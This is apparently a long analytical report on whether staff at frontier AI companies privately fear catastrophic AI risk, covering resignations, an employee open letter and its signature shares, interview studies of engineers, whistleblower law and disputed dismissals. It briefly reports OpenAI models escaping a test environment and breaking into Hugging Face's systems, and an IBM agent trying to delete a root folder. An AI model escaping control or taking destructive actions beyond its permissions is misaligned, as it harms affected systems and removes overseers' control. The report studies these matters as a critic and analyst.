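Colleagues who stayed had rarely agreed in public with people who resigned earlier, but this time two team leaders at Anthropic backed much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same post, he put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He added that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

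Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct here", which many people took as an endorsement of everything Coxon had said. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) includes a copy of the exchange, which shows that "here" referred to the post about what AI developers believe. Hubinger did not agree that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. He also did not confirm Coxon's timing. Coxon wrote that developers think AI could kill everybody "by the end of the decade", whereas Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036. The claim that AI "could" do this is also weak, since somebody who puts the chance at 1% would agree with it.

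Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. Nolan reports that he said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, the people with the most power to change a company's course are also the most worried, and it becomes more important to explain why they don't act. But Marks gave no figures, and seniority and concern might go together for at least two reasons. Senior staff may know more about unreleased models. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI to start a company that they presented as safer, so many of its senior people may have been worried long before they became senior. The pattern might not hold at a company with a different history, such as Meta.

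Marks also said he thinks companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic usually cites fear of competitors to justify being at the frontier. Commercial pressure is a less flattering reason, and it carries some weight as evidence because a current team leader gave it. Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

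Sceptics suspect that such warnings are advertising, part of a push to make the products seem all-powerful (Fortune, 2026). Axios found that many people had treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Marketing could explain a warning that AI is extraordinarily powerful, but it is a poor explanation for telling prospective shareholders that the company has no plan for controlling its main future product.

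Still, Hubinger and Marks probably risked less by speaking out than staff elsewhere would have. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks, so an employee who gives an alarming estimate is hardly defying the company. The two posts are good evidence of what Hubinger and Marks think, but they do little to show that worried staff at other companies feel free to speak.

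Neither company responded at first, the Associated Press reported in ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic later said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "unprecedented risks". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that it pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework, the responsible scaling policy. The reply did not address the charge that executives express more fear in private than in public. OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo.

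Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) says its reporters had been talking for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who had sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". This supports Coxon's claim that insiders are privately afraid, and suggests that the fear is not confined to Anthropic. But people who talk to reporters are not a representative sample. To show that insiders downplay the risks, the reporters would also have needed to compare what their sources told them with what those sources say publicly.

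Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd. But he thinks Coxon can testify to views that may be common, though presumably not universal, at the two companies, and he believes at least some insiders sincerely hold these fears. He doubts that they have much expertise about how the world works beyond their technical field.

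Marcus seems right to treat these as separate matters. Coxon says that his colleagues are afraid, which he was in a position to observe. His claim that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power" is a forecast. Experience of pretraining is more useful for predicting what models will be able to do than whether they could overcome armies, governments and everybody else. Insiders' testimony can establish that they are worried, but saying that they "understand" the risks also implies that they are right to be.

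### Resignations for other reasons

News reports often group Coxon with Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and resigned in February 2026. Fortune quotes his warning that "the world is in peril". Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* has a longer extract, which continues "and not just from AI, or bioweapons" and mentions a series of interconnected crises. Sharma was clearly troubled by AI, but he did not predict in this passage that it would kill everybody.

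His letter bears more directly on whether insiders live up to their beliefs. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He was accusing people of doing less than their own values required. But in those passages he did not say which decisions he had in mind or who had applied the pressure, so outsiders cannot check the accusation.

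Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who had left OpenAI the previous September, reportedly told colleagues in an internal message that he was frustrated that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use, according to The American Bazaar. If he was right, OpenAI was withholding unwelcome findings. His case is closer to concealment than Leike's or Sharma's, but it concerns research on how people use AI, not a belief among insiders that AI might cause extinction.

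### *Pacing the Frontier*

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed a much milder document, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. It was published on 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said society might therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier.

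The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, makes this distinction clear and quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Other outlets were less careful. ABC7, for example, reported in a headline that employees were "calling for a slowdown".

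The signatories included people with real authority at four AI companies. Amodei signed with his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's signatories included Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Amodei was the only chief executive of the four companies among the prominent names at the top of the list.

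*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more reserved, saying that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. One would expect such endorsements from companies that feel unable to slow down alone, but endorsing the letter was also easy because it placed no obligation on either company.

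The signatories wanted different things. In the comments accompanying the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Micah Carroll thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon be urgent. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now "kind of" wished it were harder.

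Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as extremely dangerous, thought the letter was "softpedaling". Its opening sentences call a better future "not guaranteed", although Soares said experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. He said that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. In his commentary, thezvi agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it because it allowed people with different views of the risk to sign the letter.

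In this documented case, insiders with strong fears signed a mildly worded letter. This is weak evidence that they conceal what they think, because Gao and Carroll published their stronger views next to the letter, where anybody could read them. The mild wording seems to have been needed to get many signatures. Because the letter does not use the word "extinction", readers cannot infer from a signature that somebody fears it.

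### Counting the signatures

On launch day there were 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub saved (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*). The total passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by September. To know what share of each company signed, one also needs headcounts. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, took these from LinkedIn on the day of the launch. Dividing the launch-day signatures by his headcounts gives the following:

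| Employer | Signatories at launch | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | at most 1.9% of DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | no comparable figure | well below 1% of the whole company |

Across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the share of staff who signed is about 4%. The Google figure is too high for DeepMind, because some signatories worked in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The 191 Google signatories are about 0.1% of staff at its parent company, Alphabet, which had nearly 200,000 employees in 2025. The LinkedIn headcounts are also rough, because they include anyone who lists the company as an employer. But even if they were twice the true figures, the share would be only 19% at Anthropic and 6% at OpenAI.

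The other 90% or more may have had reasons for not signing besides doubting the risk. Some may not have heard about the letter before it appeared. Others may worry about AI but dislike giving governments this power, or think, like Soares, that the letter was too weak. A recruiter or an accountant may have no opinion on automated AI research, although at least one recruiter did sign. Some people never sign petitions. People who feared for their careers may have kept quiet, although the organisers let people sign anonymously.

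Signing is also imperfect evidence of belief. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, and some may have signed partly for that reason. The count is better read as a minimum. More than 1,100 people in the industry were willing to endorse a statement that AI development might outrun human control. This shows that the worry extends well beyond the handful of people who resign, but it can't be used to estimate how common the worry is.

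The difference between companies is more informative than the absolute numbers. Staff at Anthropic were three times as likely to sign as staff at OpenAI, which fits Coxon's view that Anthropic's employees take the stakes more seriously. But they may also have been following Amodei's example, or the signature drive may have been better organised at Anthropic. The count is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

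In thezvi's judgement, far more than 4% of the biggest names signed, as we would expect if Marks is right that concern rises with rank. But thezvi also thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, which could produce the same pattern even if concern did not rise with rank.

### What two other letters add

A far larger share of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. About 700 of roughly 770 employees (91%) threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. This shows that nearly everyone at OpenAI could unite behind a demand within days when they cared enough about it.

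The employees who signed in 2023 had reasons besides loyalty to their boss, so the gap between 91% and 3.2% does not show that staff were indifferent to the risks. Their company might have collapsed and their shares might have lost their value. In a company of 770 people, colleagues would also notice who had not signed. The employees were asking for something that could happen that week, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* offered its signatories no such immediate result.

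OpenAI was also nearly fourteen times as large by July 2026, if the LinkedIn figure is right, so most of its employees had joined since the crisis. The 330 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would have made up 43% of the company in 2023. The number of worried employees can therefore grow while their share of the staff falls, if a company hires quickly enough from a wider pool.

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking the leaders of both companies to "stand together" and refuse to let the US Defense Department use their AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had already refused these uses, and the department was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept them. Refusing could have cost the two companies government business. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, the letter had more than 160 signatures from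 Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on its first Thursday evening. That was around 0.08% of Alphabet's staff and at least 0.4% of OpenAI's, which Axios put at under 10,000.

These counts are too early to compare directly with those for *Pacing the Frontier*, and the February letter was about how governments use AI, not about losing control of it. But the letter shows that some employees will publicly ask their own company to give something up. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to act and had the approval of its signatories' employers, so it was a weaker test of whether staff would challenge their employers.

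Both letters were also meant to let people in the industry know what others thought. The February signatories wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he thought it would help to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Worried employees may all keep quiet if each wrongly believes that most colleagues are relaxed. A long list of names can correct that belief and lead more people to speak. The burst of candour in September 2026 may therefore partly reflect a change in what people felt able to say, and not only in what they believed.

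### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

Resignation letters overrepresent worried staff, because a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to resign over it. The best-known insiders who have shared their views while staying in their jobs are also unusual. Hubinger and Marks both lead safety research at the company that talks most about catastrophe, so their views are weak evidence of what a typical engineer at Google or Meta thinks.

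There is also good reason to think public statements understate the concern. Coxon gave up shares when he left, and Mills points out that other researchers who had resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably when their shares had vested. Someone whose shares have not yet vested may agree with Coxon but say nothing until they have. Others may think they can do more good by staying on friendly terms with their managers. Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether Coxon would have done better to press for safety from within. Some staff fear retaliation, the subject of the 2024 Right to Warn letter, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have added to that fear.

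The anonymous signatures are a small sign of how much people hold back. Almost a quarter of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* at launch withheld their names, even though the letter was mild and some of the most senior people in the industry had signed it openly. Some of the 267 anonymous signers may just dislike publicity. But if that many were reluctant to be seen agreeing with their own company's leaders, staff who disagree with those leaders probably have stronger reasons to stay anonymous or say nothing.

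## What keeps concerned staff from acting inside companies

Most worried employees neither resign nor post warnings. To affect what their company builds, they have to persuade someone with authority to spend time or money on a risk. Researchers have interviewed engineers about what makes this difficult, though mostly at firms that don't build frontier models. The evidence from frontier companies is largely contracts, dismissals and a few insiders' accounts.

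### Engineers who see harms and can't prevent them

*Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026), from the University of Manchester, is the academic study closest to the popular claim. It draws on interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. The study used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from what participants tell them instead of testing a hypothesis. Its central category is "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers recognised harms and often wanted to prevent them, but couldn't affect the outcome. The paper reports that this held for every participant, whatever their experience, employer or speciality.

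One paper describes five mechanisms that keep concerned staff from acting. Engineers who work far from a product's users feel less responsible for what happens to those users. Tools and checklists replace ethical judgement. Managers reward speed over rigour, and commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over the years. Companies also ask engineers to make ethical judgements they have no training for. The paper calls the result "compliance theatre", in which a company can document its ethics without practising them.

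The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) lists ordinary harms: inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions, systems that are hard to explain, and automated judgement in matters that seriously affect people's lives. The announcement omits the number of engineers who took part, and the team plans a larger survey to test the findings. Until then, the study is better evidence that obstacles to acting exist than of how common they are.

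The study also relies on engineers' accounts of themselves, and most people would rather report that their employer stopped them than that they didn't try very hard. One participant thought that all of the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised". If so, managers had no chance to reject them. Alessia Vlasceanu, the lead researcher, says that raising concerns "costs you professionally". That would explain the silence, but a manager who never hears a concern might explain the lack of action differently.

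Vlasceanu also concludes that more ethics training for individual engineers won't solve the problem. A survey of more than 500 working engineers, reported in The Conversation, gives some reason to doubt this. Engineers with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have taken action. The trained engineers may have cared more to begin with, and their actions may not have succeeded. But if training does make people more likely to object, then workplace structure doesn't fully explain why concerned staff don't act.

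Like the Manchester study, earlier research suggests that concerned staff often lack the power to act. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues drew on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with software engineers, whose concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because of insecure jobs and their employers' incentives. A review by Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists "power to act" as one of four common barriers.

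Staff employed to work on ethics also struggle to act on their concerns. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews with such staff at technology companies and observations of industry workshops and training. According to a summary by the university institute Stanford HAI, these teams lacked resources, support from leaders and the authority to act on the problems they found. Product teams often consulted them too close to a launch. Ethics staff had to rely on personal persuasion, so they made progress with some product teams and none with others. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), which draws on 26 interviews, found that ethics staff could get further by presenting their concerns as a matter of regulation or product quality. This approach works for a biased hiring tool, which may break the law, but is less help with a danger that no regulation covers and that doesn't make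 the current product worse.

### How IBM developers rank risks

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied how teams at IBM decide which risks to deal with. They interviewed 35 developers from different product teams who had all worked on reducing the risks of AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks with some independence. Each developer filled in a questionnaire about their product before the interview. In the interview, they ranked five risks that the researchers had picked at random from those the developer considered relevant. They then took one risk that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against each.

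Developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success. When they explained their rankings, 14 developers mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would want to use it, 12 failures after launch and 11 legal compliance. Such risks can be serious. IBM's cybersecurity team, for example, had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, which holds all the other files on a system. But developers paid less attention to wider effects such as lost jobs. The developer whose agent had been flagged gave low priority to the risk that it would exploit users' trust, because that risk came later on the product's "road map".

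The developers also described what discouraged them from reducing risks:

| Obstacle | Developers who mentioned it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards take extra engineering work | 22 |
| The risk seems to belong to another team or role | 15 |
| Safeguards make the agent less useful | 12 |
| Other business priorities come first | 10 |
| There is too little time | 9 |
| Extra checks make the agent slower or costlier to run | 6 |

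All of these reasons can lead a company to neglect a risk without anybody punishing or silencing a critic. One developer, a self-described "tech guy", said that regulatory concerns were "not really my concern". Other developers at IBM may fear speaking up. Participants had some reason not to mention such a fear, because the interviewer and the two other people who coded the transcripts all worked for IBM at the time.

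Lee and colleagues' findings also complicate the idea that engineers already know the risks. In the Manchester study, all the participants were aware of the risks, but their workplaces made it hard to act. At IBM, the developers' work influenced which risks they noticed. They readily saw dangers close to the product but had more trouble anticipating harms to society, partly because they had little guidance. The studies may differ because of the questions they asked, since people who agree to talk about ethics will probably think of ethical concerns. Still, the difference suggests that some people who seem to be failing to act on a risk have not noticed it.

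### How far the findings carry over

Nearly all of this research concerns ordinary product harms at ordinary firms. IBM builds AI models but is not usually counted as a frontier company. None of these studies examined whether engineers kept building AI despite believing it could cause human extinction.

Some of the obstacles should nevertheless be at least as strong at a frontier company. In a workforce of several thousand, people can easily assume that a danger is someone else's job. The trade-off between safeguards and usefulness is also likely to be sharper, because most of the IBM developers' safeguards restricted what an agent could do, and frontier companies compete on what their agents can do. Existential risk would rank especially low by the IBM developers' criteria, since it concerns future systems and customers are unlikely to complain about it until it is too late. If frontier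 staff rank risks in the same way, we should expect them to work hard on stopping agents from deleting files and much less on whether people could control a superintelligence.

Other differences may make it easier for concerned staff at frontier companies to act. These companies employ teams to study catastrophic risks, and several of their leaders say they are worried about these risks. Their researchers are also scarce and expensive to hire, which should give them more influence than a typical software engineer. The interview studies can suggest which obstacles to look for at frontier companies, but only evidence from inside the companies can show whether those obstacles exist there.

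### Why frontier researchers keep building

The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026 that she had spoken off the record with researchers from frontier companies, both friends and strangers, for about an hour each about what they expected from AI. She asked what advice they would give an average 17-year-old. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea, and Sun got the impression of a "quiet consensus" that AI would displace huge numbers of workers within a few years.

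Sun's conversations with researchers support the view that insiders privately expect serious harm, but the harm they agreed on was unemployment. Some also thought AI might kill everyone, though Sun gives no figures. She chose whom to talk to, and her sources spoke off the record, so others can't check how typical they were.

Some of the researchers said they carried on because they were optimistic about the benefits, some because they thought the technology would arrive whatever they did, and others because they wanted to secure their own future before automation created a "permanent underclass". The worse someone with this last motive expects things to get for everyone else, the more reason they have to keep a lucrative job at an AI company.

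A smaller number of people in the wider AI community did not particularly want humans to stay in charge. One told Sun that he worried more about a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show", meaning people. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the companies. But someone who holds it can fully understand that humanity might lose control and see no reason to prevent it. Their inaction would be consistent with their beliefs but would still fail almost any standard an outside regulator might set.

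Sun also describes a social penalty for caution in Silicon Valley, where "doomer" has become a low-status label for a pessimist who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. She thinks the label mainly affects young people choosing between safety research and making models more capable. They can absorb this attitude well before they have an employer whose reaction they might fear. She thinks technical safety research carries somewhat less stigma, partly because Hinton and other pioneers have raised the alarm.

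### What speaking can cost

Hinton said on One Decision that he had turned down Google's offer to let him stay and speak freely because "you can't bite the hand that feeds you". He thought that anyone who takes a company's money will be influenced by its interests, and that "inevitably, you'll do self censorship".

He never tested this prediction about himself, and "inevitably" seems too strong. Hubinger and Marks, the two team leaders who publicly backed much of Coxon's warning, were Anthropic employees at the time. But an employee may feel free to call AI dangerous, especially when the chief executive agrees, and still self-censor criticism of the company's own decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" out of loyalty or because it is true.

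Departing OpenAI employees once risked losing vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned, if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024 without signing, said the equity at stake was at least 85% of his family's net worth. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that staff had raised concerns about these agreements.

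The terms became public in May 2024. Altman said that he had not known about them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises. The agreements are the clearest documentary evidence that a frontier company made it financially risky for former employees to criticize it, whether or not it ever took back their equity. They covered all criticism, so they don't show that OpenAI was hiding a belief in existential risk. But because of them, the silence of people who left before May 2024 can't be taken as a sign that they had no complaints.

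With the agreements withdrawn, employees still have an incentive to stay quiet, because they normally lose their unvested shares if they leave or the company dismisses them. This can discourage them from speaking up even if the employer never threatens anyone.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, seven of them named, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The full text, which VentureBeat published, also argues that ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with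 the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to protect employees who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline can help an employee whose manager is the problem, but it doesn't address the main objection in the insiders' letter, that staff could take their concerns only to the company. In a separate letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether it followed the same practices itself.

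A more recent survey suggests that the fear is widespread, but its results are hard to interpret. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of AI workers polled by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. The headline is about safety, but the question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, which would include being afraid to tell the boss that a sales demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier companies. The survey is consistent with the idea that money and reputation keep people quiet, but the 82% figure can't be used to estimate how many people at OpenAI or Google are hiding fears about catastrophe.

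### The dismissals of October 2026

A recent dispute over retaliation involves three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026 that the company had dismissed them, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later they published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to three of the company's safety and advisory bodies.

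OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

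The two accounts could both be true. OpenAI could have a genuine rule about sensitive information that the researchers broke while doing safety work they considered essential. To judge who is right, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed somebody who was equally careless, or equally open, with a commercial partner. That would take the investigation's findings and some comparable cases.

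The effect on colleagues depends much less on who is right. The three wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working at OpenAI. They are interested parties, but the fear would be reasonable. If a researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can be fired over how he did so, and nobody outside the investigation knows exactly what he did wrong, everybody else is safest sharing less. That would be a problem for safety even if all three dismissals were justified, because outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them.

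### What whistleblower law covers

The main American law written to protect AI company employees who report serious risks is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 itself, and from using contracts to prevent those reports. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This can include a model escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who reported a concern on the company's response.

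These provisions protect only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher should qualify, but someone who trains models, as Coxon did, might not. The provisions cover reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. So even if Korbak counts as a covered employee, the provisions may not protect the conversations with METR that he says led to his dismissal. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees too, but mainly when they report lawbreaking.

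A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. But the person must have reasonable grounds to think that the information is true and concerns a breach.

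The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would reach further within the United States. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal authorities, Congress or their own superiors about security weaknesses or about substantial dangers to public safety. Employers could not make them sign this protection away.

All three would leave a gap in protection for the kind of disagreement that matters most here. Suppose an engineer thinks their company is developing superintelligence too fast, but the company is breaking no law and there is no specific incident to report. The engineer might persuade a regulator that the danger is substantial enough to qualify under SB 53 or the federal bill. But none of the three would clearly protect them if they took the same argument to a newspaper with internal documents to support it.

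### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Vojta Kovařík's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that a company could act recklessly even if almost everyone in it would prefer that it didn't. Kovařík starts with a deliberately simple example in which a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with nothing happening otherwise, and the certain loss of 20% of its market share.

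For a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, since either leaves it worth nothing. If its value is proportional to its market share, risking the end of the world costs it 10% of that value on average, while caution costs 20%. So it takes the risk, though any sane employee would rather lose the market share. Kovařík then suggests several ways the company could get its staff to go along.

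One obstacle is selective hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but people's estimates are scattered widely around that figure. If a company hires only people who think the risk is low enough to accept, its whole staff will sincerely believe the gamble is safe. The company could also end up with people too shy to object. A preference for candidates who "fit the culture" could have the same effect without anyone planning it.

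Another obstacle is that dissenters struggle to coordinate. If the company replaces anyone who objects with someone who will comply, each employee can reason that by objecting they would lose their job and change nothing. Together they might be able to stop the project. Kovařík notes that replacing people still causes delays and probably means hiring someone less skilled, so a lone refusal has some effect. OpenAI's staff showed how much power they have together in November 2023, when they threatened to leave and Altman returned within days.

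The company could also split up information. If recognising the danger requires knowing three separate facts, and a different team works on each, nobody may see the whole. This too could happen without a plan, because teams in large organisations don't talk to each other much.

Kovařík offered these mechanisms to show that such a company is possible, not to describe a real one, and asked people with inside knowledge which of them matter. In the comments, Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, guessed that selective hiring is "very real", mainly because people who are worried about existential risk refuse to join OpenAI. Gao added that those who do join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Gao thought information barriers mattered much less, because they rarely determined whether someone was worried.

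Gao also guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI do not take existential risk from AI seriously, and that a majority may not really take artificial general intelligence seriously either. Coxon later complained, similarly, that the company's staff had not "deeply internalized" the stakes. Both are impressions from people much more worried than average, who may underestimate how much their colleagues worry in private. But if they are right, the popular claim is wrong about most of OpenAI's staff, because they do not fear extinction from AI.

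Another commenter was not surprised but called it "insane", given that the heads of the companies keep warning about extinction, and asked whether discussing such disagreements was taboo. Gao thought it could be explained without a taboo, because for most people a job is just a job. The average Amazon employee, Gao argued, probably has no strong opinion on the future of delivery drones either. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year Gao had been there, which made it very difficult to keep a shared outlook.

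Gao described pressures on the worried minority much like those that Lee and colleagues found at IBM. People get promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company, so alignment research gets a "huge boost" if it can improve a model's capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in an existing product. Gao thought this was probably why so much work described as alignment concerns current models rather than the far more capable systems that might follow. The similarity is useful evidence because Gao's account comes from inside a frontier company and concerns the risk that the interview studies leave out.

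Gao did not think that OpenAI often fired people for caring about existential risk, and could think of only one person it had arguably fired for acting on that concern, Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. Gao called the circumstances complicated. In *OpenAI #8*, the commentator Zvi summarises Aschenbrenner's account that he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign and had written a memo about what he saw at the company. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. Gao evidently wrote before October 2026, when the company dismissed three more safety researchers, also for allegedly sharing information with outsiders. Four disputed cases are few for a company of thousands, but perhaps not relative to the number of staff who work on catastrophic risk.

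A low number of dismissals is also weaker reassurance than it seems. One commenter argued that if a company sidelines people with strong views on safety until they leave, and its reputation keeps others from applying, it has filtered them out without firing anyone. Gao agreed that most worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy, and called that bad but "quite different" from firing them. People who leave this way keep their reputation and probably their vested shares, but the effect on the company's decisions may be much the same, since the people most likely to object are gone in either case.

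One reader who replied to Kovařík suggested that a company count the employees who had voiced a serious disagreement with its direction, then check how many were still there two years later and how many were on the same team. Comparing them with colleagues who had raised no objection would show whether dissenters leave at an unusual rate. Companies have personnel records for part of this, but they would need to ask staff about disagreements that never reached a manager.

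## Company promises, public statements and filings compared with conduct

Accounts from staff depend on who is willing to talk, but promises, testimony and legal filings stay on the record, so anyone can compare them with what a company did later. That comparison can test two parts of the claim about insiders, namely whether companies kept their safety promises and whether their leaders play down the risks in public.

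### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting the weights of unreleased models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its developer's safeguards.

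The White House set up no way to check whether the companies complied. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the commitments. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, so leaks and press reports did not count.

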